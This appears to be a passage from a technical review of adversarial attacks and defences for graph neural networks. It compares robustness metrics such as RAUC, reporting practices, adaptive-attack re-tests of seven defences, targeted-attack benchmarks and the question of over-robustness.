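### Stopping where the graph becomes useless

Mujkanovic and colleagues stop at the budget where a defender would do better to throw the graph away. Beyond 10% in the example, nobody should use P, because the MLP is more accurate. They call their measure the relative area under the curve (RAUC):

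RAUC = ∫ from 0 to b₀ of (c(b) − a) db

Here c(b) is the model's accuracy at budget b, a is the MLP's accuracy, and b₀ is the budget at which the model's accuracy falls to the MLP's. Only the area above the MLP's accuracy counts.

For P, b₀ is 10%. P starts 24 points above the MLP, is 12 points above it at a budget of 5%, and reaches its level at 10%. The area is

5 × (24 + 12)/2 + 5 × (12 + 0)/2 = 90 + 30 = 120

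Mujkanovic and colleagues then rescale the result so that an MLP scores 0% and a model that is always right scores 100%. A perfect model never falls to the MLP's level, so its area depends on the largest budget considered. With a limit of 15%, that area is 40 × 15 = 600, which gives P a RAUC of 120/600 = 20%. The area for Q is 75 + 45 + 15 = 135, or 22.5%. Q scores higher because it stays more accurate than the MLP up to a larger budget, even though it is less accurate than P on the clean graph.

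A RAUC of 20% doesn't mean the model labels 20% of the nodes correctly, and values from different graphs are hard to compare. If the MLP's accuracy were 70% instead of 60%, P would reach that accuracy at a budget of about 5.8%, and the same curve would give a RAUC of only 9%.

The MLP is also the wrong baseline when the attacker changes features, because it is vulnerable too. For these attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges and ignores features. On a graph without features, such as PolBlogs, an MLP has nothing to learn from and could do little better than chance.

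### Why 90% success and 8 lost points don't compare

If one paper reports that a targeted attack had a success rate of 90%, and another reports that a global attack lowered a model's accuracy by 8 percentage points, we can't tell from those figures which attack is stronger or by how much.

Percentages reported for targeted and non-targeted attacks often have different bases. Metattack raised a GCN's misclassification rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%, an increase of 7.9 points over all unlabelled papers. A targeted study would usually leave out the 16.6% that were misclassified before the attack. Of the remaining 83.4%, at least 9.5% changed from right to wrong. Zügner and Günnemann also describe this result as a relative increase of up to 48%, because 7.9 is 48% of 16.6. A reader who saw only the 48% could easily mistake it for a success rate.

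The two results wouldn't be comparable even on the same base, because each target in the 90% had its own changed graph and usually its own budget, while a single changed graph caused the whole 7.9-point loss. The targets may also be unusually easy or hard to attack.

For a fair comparison, targeted and non-targeted attacks have to go through the same experiment. Zügner and Günnemann did this by running Nettack, a targeted attack, on random targets in Citeseer and keeping all the changes in one graph. One could also take the graph produced by a non-targeted attack and count how many of a fixed set of targets it causes the model to mislabel, but the non-targeted attack would be at a disadvantage unless it knew the targets.

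### What a paper must report

Ngo and colleagues ask for a victim model with properly tuned settings, results averaged over several public splits with standard deviations, structurally varied targets, and tests on models with and without defences. A reader needs a few more details to interpret the figures. For both kinds of attack, a paper should state:

- The exact graph, including its numbers of nodes and edges. The "Cora ML" of Mujkanovic and colleagues has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, while Metattack's has 2,810 and 7,981. A budget of 5% therefore means 253 flips in one study and 399 in the other.
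- The share of nodes with labels, and which nodes count as test nodes.
- The victim model, how the researchers chose its settings, and its accuracy before the attack. Ngo and colleagues choose settings such as the number of layers separately for each split, using validation nodes on the clean graph.
- Whether the attack is evasion or poisoning, and how often the victim trained again.
- What the attacker knew, and whether the attack was designed for this victim or copied from a surrogate.
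- The budget as a number of changes, and which edges, features or new nodes the attacker could use.
- The numbers of splits and runs, and what any "±" means.

For a targeted attack, the paper should also give:

- The number of targets and the rule for choosing them, including which model had to label them correctly.
- Separate results for different degrees and margins.
- The share of targets that the victim mislabels after retraining on the clean graph, if the attack is poisoning.
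- Whether success means any wrong class or one that the attacker chose.

For a global attack, it should add:

- Whether the loss of accuracy is in percentage points or relative to the clean error.
- The accuracy of a model that ignores whatever the attacker can change, such as an MLP for attacks on edges.
- For an area under a curve, the largest budget and the baseline.

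## Do the published results survive stronger and fairer tests?

Testing a defence against weak attacks, or an attack on easy targets, makes it look better than it is. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore re-tested well-known defences with stronger attacks, and Ngo and colleagues re-tested well-known attacks on harder targets and more carefully tuned models.

### Seven defences and attackers who know them

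A defended model is a GNN with added protection against attacks. Researchers usually test one by attacking an ordinary GCN and then running the defended model on the changed graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on defences and found that almost none had tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. They chose seven defences of different kinds, most of them highly cited, before running any experiments, and then designed adaptive attacks against each.

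| Defence | How it works | How the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | deletes edges between nodes with too few features in common | considers only edges that the filter would keep |
| SVD-GCN | replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler one that keeps only its main patterns | favours edges that survive the simplification |
| ProGNN | learns a cleaned-up graph along with the weights | practises on several copies trained from different random seeds |
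| GRAND | hides random nodes' features during training and rewards consistent predictions | starts from changes that worked against ProGNN |
| GNNGuard | reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes, or drops them, in every layer | switches off the filter while computing gradients |
| RGCN | represents nodes by probability distributions and gives uncertain features less weight | needs only an ordinary gradient attack on the model itself |
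| Soft-Median-GDC | replaces the average over neighbours with something close to a median | alters the calculation so that every possible edge has a gradient |

Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to break. It measures the similarity of two papers by dividing the number of words they share by the number that appear in at least one of them, and filters out links between dissimilar papers. Attacks on an ordinary GCN tend to link dissimilar papers, so the filter catches many of the false links. An attacker who knows about the filter can instead pick papers from another class that share a few words with the target. The most damaging changes to the graph joined papers of different classes just as often for Jaccard-GCN as for an undefended GCN, which suggests that shared words are a poor way to recognise harmful links.

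Breaking SVD-GCN took about three days. Its designers had noticed that Nettack mostly disturbs the fine detail of the adjacency matrix, so SVD-GCN discards that detail. But adding links to well-connected nodes changes the matrix's main patterns, which SVD-GCN keeps. Global attacks that exploited this changed only 2% of the edges, or about 100 flips, and pushed SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML below 24%, far lower than that of an undefended GCN under attack.

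Across the seven defences, measured robustness was about 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under attacks copied from a GCN. This is a relative fall in the area under the accuracy curve (RAUC for global attacks), not in accuracy itself, so a defence with a RAUC of 20% would typically drop to about 12%. The fall was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than a plain GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings, though less than their designers had reported.

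Mujkanovic and colleagues searched for settings that made each defence, and the GCN, as robust as possible without lowering accuracy on the clean graph, so bad tuning doesn't explain these results. They also point out that several groups had already developed attacks specifically for GCNs, whereas their own attacks on the defences were new. Further work on attacks would therefore probably lower the defences' figures more than the GCN's.

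### Did the same attacks and defences do well in every setting?

The strongest attack depended on both the goal and the timing:

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | greedy brute force, followed by PGD | usually greedy brute force, though PGD and Nettack did better against some defences |
| Global | PGD | Meta-PGD, slightly ahead of Metattack |

Greedy brute force needs no gradients. The attacker tries every possible flip at the target or one of its neighbours, runs the defended model each time, and keeps the flip that does the most damage. For a target with three edges in this version of Cora-ML, choosing each flip takes about 10,000 runs of the model. This is practical for one node but not for a global attack, where the attacker would have to try about three million pairs of nodes to choose each flip.

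The targeted poisoning results are less conclusive than the others. Mujkanovic and colleagues computed these attacks against a trained model and then retrained it on the changed graph, so the attacks, unlike Metattack, didn't exploit the training process. A defence that looked robust in these tests might fail against a targeted attack designed for poisoning.

Most defences gained little or nothing over a GCN against either kind of attack. Results also depended on the graph, as GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML. No defence was reliably better than a GCN in all four settings on both graphs.

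Targeted and global attacks required different changes to the graph. Both relied mainly on adding edges, but removing edges mattered much more in targeted attacks. Against Soft-Median-GDC, targeted attackers also had to choose new neighbours with features similar to the target's, probably because a few outliers have little effect on a median. Successful global attacks showed no such preference, perhaps because they make so many changes that false neighbours are no longer outliers.

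A node's degree also affected targeted and global attacks differently. In targeted attacks, one flip on a target with one edge succeeded about as often as five flips on a target with five edges. Global attacks broke nodes of all degrees about equally often, which contradicts a common belief that they mainly hit nodes with few edges. This is surprising because a global attacker could save flips by attacking those nodes. But one flip can harm several nodes at once, so the number of flips needed to break each node separately may not predict well which nodes a global attack will break.

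### Attacks on harder targets

Ngo and colleagues tested only targeted attacks, but on more graphs and models. They report over 453,000 experiments, counting each training run as one. About 354,500 of these runs were used to choose the models' settings, and about 99,000 to test the attacks.

They also added a baseline, L¹D-RND, a deliberately simple attack that uses no gradients and no surrogate model. At each step, the attacker decides at random whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, the attacker randomly samples nodes that aren't linked to the target and links the target to the one with the most edges. To remove one, the attacker randomly samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one with the largest feature values in and around it.

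The table shows the percentage of targets that the model mislabelled after an evasion attack that changed one edge. Squirrel is a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages mostly belong to different classes. The large citation graph has about 169,000 papers.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GNNGuard | Squirrel, GCN | Large citation graph, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 6.3 | 24.9 | 16.0 |
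| FGA | 27.9 | 6.7 | 62.4 | out of memory |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 | too slow |
| PGD | 29.3 | 6.8 | 47.7 | out of memory |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 8.1 | 69.9 | 23.3 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 8.4 | 52.0 | 36.7 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 8.4 | 13.3 | too slow |

On Cora, the six published attacks had success rates within six points of each other against a GCN, roughly two to two and a half times the baseline's. Against GNNGuard, the baseline did almost as well as the published attacks. The rankings differed from column to column, and Nettack fell from second on Cora to last on Squirrel.

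Larger budgets helped most on homophilous graphs. With five changes, Nettack fooled the GCN on 63.7% of the Cora targets, while L¹D-RND fooled it on 32.1%. For budgets of two to five changes, Nettack did best in 36 of 48 combinations of graph, model and budget. PR-BCD did best mainly against GCNs, the kind of model it uses as its surrogate, and was less effective against other GNNs. Nettack also chooses its changes with a GCN surrogate, but they worked better than PR-BCD's on other models.

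These figures are far below the near-total success that Zügner and colleagues reported for Nettack in 2018, but the budgets and targets differ. Node degree accounts for much of the gap. The next table shows how often, on average, Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD fooled four undefended models in evasion attacks.

| Target's degree | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
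| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

When aimed at the best-connected nodes, the attacks fooled undefended models only 5% to 28% of the time. Choosing some targets by degree, rather than choosing all of them by margin or at random, lowered success rates by about 10 percentage points on average and by about 15 on PubMed. Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overstated how powerful the attacks are and how fragile GNNs are. Nodes in many real networks have far more edges than papers in Cora, so a few changes may have little effect in those networks.

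Tuning the victim model also changed the results by about five points on average. On Cora and Citeseer, tuned models were generally easier to attack than models with fixed settings. An attack tested on one untuned GCN could therefore look stronger or weaker than it would be in practice.

### Graphs where neighbours differ, and large graphs

One change fooled undefended models more often on Squirrel and Chameleon, the two graphs where linked nodes mostly differ in class, than on the citation graphs (34.0% against 27.8%, averaged over attacks and models). With five changes, the models were fooled less often on Squirrel and Chameleon than on the citation graphs (46.9% against 52.2%).

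On Squirrel, a larger budget hardly improved Nettack's success rate against a GCN. With five changes, it reached only 2.1%, while L¹D-RND reached 71.5%. GOttack, which scores edges in the same way as Nettack, also did badly. SGA uses a similarly simplified surrogate but fooled the model on more than half of the targets, so the surrogate alone doesn't explain the failure. Nettack's success on citation graphs is not a reliable guide to how well it works on graphs like Squirrel.

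Defended models seemed much safer on Squirrel and Chameleon, but a low misclassification rate can mislead. On Chameleon, no attack fooled GNNGuard on any target, because GNNGuard had deleted every edge in the graph and so couldn't be affected by changes to them. RAUC would show that a model without edges gains nothing over an MLP, but the success rate doesn't, because it covers only nodes that the model labelled correctly before the attack.

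Ngo and colleagues interpret some of these results inconsistently. In an appendix, they take a fall from 19.05% to 3.33% as evidence that GRAND deteriorates on such graphs. But these are the percentages of targets that the attacks fooled, so a lower figure is better for the defence, as they recognise in the main text. Only a comparison of accuracy before the attack could show whether GRAND resists attacks on these graphs or just makes little use of their edges.

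On the large citation graph, only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished within the 120-hour limit. SGA was the strongest, at 36.7% with one change and 58.7% with five. These results come from a single split and 150 attacks per figure, so they are less precise than those for the small graphs. Nettack needed about 21 minutes per target, compared with about half a second for SGA once its surrogate was ready. Nettack is therefore too slow for a benchmark with many targets and models, but fast enough for someone who wants to change the label of a single account.

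### Why one defence can look both strong and weak

GNNGuard was the most robust defence in the tests by Ngo and colleagues. The table gives average misclassification rates over all seven attacks on the citation graphs, for evasion and poisoning together. RobustGCN is another name for RGCN.

| Model | One change | Five changes |
|---|---|---|
| Four undefended models | 27.8% | 52.2% |
| RobustGCN | 28.8% | 55.6% |
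| GCN-Jaccard | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| ElasticGNN | 23.4% | 43.9% |
| GCORN | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| GRAND | 20.3% | 40.9% |
| GARNET | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| RUNG | 18.8% | 33.2% |
| GNNGuard | 5.5% | 17.6% |

GCORN and RUNG have no results for PubMed, where they exceeded the computing limit, so their averages cover only two graphs.

GNNGuard was also one of the seven defences that lost much of their reported robustness under adaptive attacks. Both results can be true, because an attacker who ignores the defence may choose links that it removes. Suppose an attacker could link a target to 1,000 papers of the wrong class, and the defence would filter out 950 of these links. An attacker who uses an undefended GCN as a surrogate ranks all 1,000 links by how much they would harm that GCN. If the links he ranks highest are among the 950, the defence removes every link he adds and looks almost perfect. An attacker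 who knows the filter chooses from the 50 links that it would keep.

This matches the changes that worked against GNNGuard. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the best adaptive attacks on it added edges between nodes with very similar features, since GNNGuard keeps such edges, and deleted more real edges than attacks on most other models did. An attacker using a surrogate without the filter has no reason to prefer these changes.

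Ngo and colleagues tried an adaptive version of PR-BCD that attacks the defended model directly, and report only marginal differences from the version that uses a surrogate. This is weaker evidence for the defences than it seems, because a filter that deletes an edge also hides the edge's gradient, so an attack that only follows the defended model's gradients may overlook useful changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to work around such problems for most of the seven defences, and they warn that applying PGD to a defence without doing so may give a weak attack. Ngo and colleagues say that attacks designed to get around a particular defence are outside the scope of their study.

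Even a crude attack can reveal weaknesses in a defence that looks strong in tests with a surrogate. Against GRAND, L¹D-RND did best in 26 of 30 comparisons on the citation graphs, ahead of all the gradient attacks. It doesn't adapt to GRAND, but its changes differ from those that harm a GCN most, and GRAND seems to handle L¹D-RND's changes less well.

Attacks designed for one defence sometimes work on others. In global attacks on Cora-ML, the strongest attack on a model was the one designed for it in 15 of 16 cases, but changes designed to attack ProGNN also worked well against several other models. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their changed graphs as a quick test for new defences. Failing this test shows that a defence is weak, but a defence can pass without being strong. Even SVD-GCN would partly pass if the test left out the graphs designed to attack it.

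Adaptive attacks can also remove a defense's apparent advantage on larger graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues built a version of Jaccard-GCN for the citation graph with 169,000 papers. It gave some protection against an attack transferred from a GCN, but did slightly worse than the GCN under an adaptive attack. They ran this test with only one random seed.

### What the re-tests leave out

The Graph Robustness Benchmark, which Zheng, Zou and colleagues published in 2021, mainly covers global evasion. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, it also uses only attacks transferred from another model, so its rankings of defences could be misleading, as GNNGuard's results illustrate.

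| Re-test | Targeted | Global | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Robustness Benchmark | no | mainly evasion | no |
| Mujkanovic and colleagues | evasion and poisoning | evasion and poisoning | yes, designed for each defence |
| Ngo and colleagues | evasion and poisoning | no | PR-BCD only |

Of these three, only the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues covers global poisoning, the setting for which Zügner and Günnemann designed Metattack. That study's main experiments use two small citation graphs. The larger study of targeted attacks found that results vary greatly between graphs, so the ranking of Meta-PGD and Metattack may not hold on other graphs.

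None of the seven defences uses adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately changed graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues excluded it partly because it needs a clean graph. If an attacker has already poisoned the graph, the model learns to give the same answers on graphs similar to the poisoned one, which could strengthen the attack.

### Is the new label really wrong?

All of these tests assume that the target's true class stays the same after the attack. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) question this in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. People can usually see that a slightly altered photograph still shows the same object, but they can't check a graph this way. Most nodes in real graphs have few edges, so an attacker with even a small budget may be able to replace all of a node's neighbours. If links are evidence of a node's class, the changed graph may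 indicate a different class, and a model that predicts that class isn't making a mistake.

To test this, they generated artificial graphs in which they could calculate the most likely class exactly:

1. Give each node one of two classes by a coin flip.
2. Draw its features from a bell curve whose centre depends on the class.
3. Link each pair of nodes with probability p if they share a class and probability q if they don't.

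Because the rules are known, the best possible classifier (the Bayes classifier) can compute which class is more likely from a node's features and links. Gosch and colleagues use its output as the correct label, both before and after an attack.

Suppose a paper's words make "neural networks" three times as likely as "theory". The paper has three links, all to neural-networks papers, and each link makes the linked paper's class four times as likely. With a budget of five link changes (the degree plus two), the attacker first removes the three links and then adds two links to theory papers.

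| Changes made | Odds of "neural networks" to "theory" | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 192 to 1 | neural networks |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | neural networks |
| 4 | 3 to 4 | theory |
| 5 | 3 to 16 | theory |

An ordinary test counts the answer "theory" after five changes as a successful attack. Gosch and colleagues define success more strictly. The model must have been right before the attack, the best answer must not have changed, and the model must now give a different answer. In this example, an attack can meet that definition only within the first three changes. If the model still answers "neural networks" after four or five changes, they call it over-robust, because it keeps a label that the graph no longer supports.

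The study covered evasion attacks that change a single target node's own edges. For most nodes, the usual limits on edge changes allowed many graphs in which the node's best label had changed. Every GNN tested was over-robust, meaning that it sometimes kept its prediction after the best label had changed, and this over-robustness made up a considerable part of the robustness measured by ordinary tests. Real graphs showed similar patterns, but the evidence there is less direct because nobody knows the exact rules that generated them. The GNNs were also vulnerable to attacks that left the best label unchanged, so changed labels don't account for all of the published attack successes.

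Gosch and colleagues combined the GNN's predictions with the known labels and spread both along the edges. This simple addition made the models much less over-robust without reducing their accuracy or their resistance to genuine attacks. They also prove that accuracy and robustness needn't conflict when a model labels one new node. A model that always agrees with the Bayes classifier has the best possible accuracy, and by definition it is neither fooled nor over-robust.

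Mujkanovic and colleagues also found no conflict between accuracy and robustness, since the defences with the highest accuracy on the clean graph tended to have the highest RAUC. But RAUC rises with accuracy on the clean graph, so some of this correlation comes from the measure itself.

The objection matters most for targeted attacks that allow many changes to nodes with few edges. Ngo and colleagues, for example, allowed five changes to a paper with one link, and such papers were also the easiest to attack. The objection applies less to tests with a single change. Nettack's limit on the degree distribution doesn't solve the problem. Gosch and colleagues point out that an attacker could repeatedly swap the endpoints of two edges until the whole graph was rewired, without changing any node's degree.

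Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but still use a plain budget, partly because most work on attacks and defences does the same. They consider the degree distribution an arbitrary choice of limit and see no clear connection between it and a node's class.

How much the objection matters in practice depends on what the label describes. A user's interests may change when he joins a new circle of friends. But a paper on neural networks doesn't become a theory paper because somebody adds false citations to a database, and a fraudster remains a fraudster after linking his account to honest customers. In these two cases the attacker has falsified the evidence, and the wrong label does harm even if the Bayes classifier would choose it too. A more robust GNN may not help then, and the shop would need information that the attacker can't change, such as payment records.

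### How realistic are the attackers?

Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that, outside a laboratory, an attacker is unlikely to know the model's weights, the data and every detail of the defence. They assume such an attacker because a model that withstands this one should also withstand weaker ones. Ngo and colleagues prefer gray-box attackers, who don't know the model or its defence. This is closer to many real situations, but these attackers still have the training labels, which a shop's customers, for example, normally wouldn't. Keeping the defence secret is also risky, since an attacker who learns or guesses how it works may need only half an hour to get around it.

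A targeted attacker needs less access than a non-targeted one. A fraudster can already edit his own account, and in the earlier experiments Nettack did significant damage with access to only a tenth of the graph. Ngo and colleagues add that targeted attacks are often harder to detect in real systems. The targeted attacker's main difficulty is a target with many links, which may take dozens of changes.

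A global attacker usually needs to change edges all over the graph. On the citation graph with 169,000 papers, a budget of 5% of the edges would mean about 58,000 changes, mostly between papers the attacker didn't write. This is plausible for someone who has access to the database or supplies much of its data, but much less so for an ordinary user. Metattack also lost most of its effect when the attacker could see only 30% of the nodes. PR-BCD can attack a graph of this size within minutes, so computing power isn't the main obstacle.
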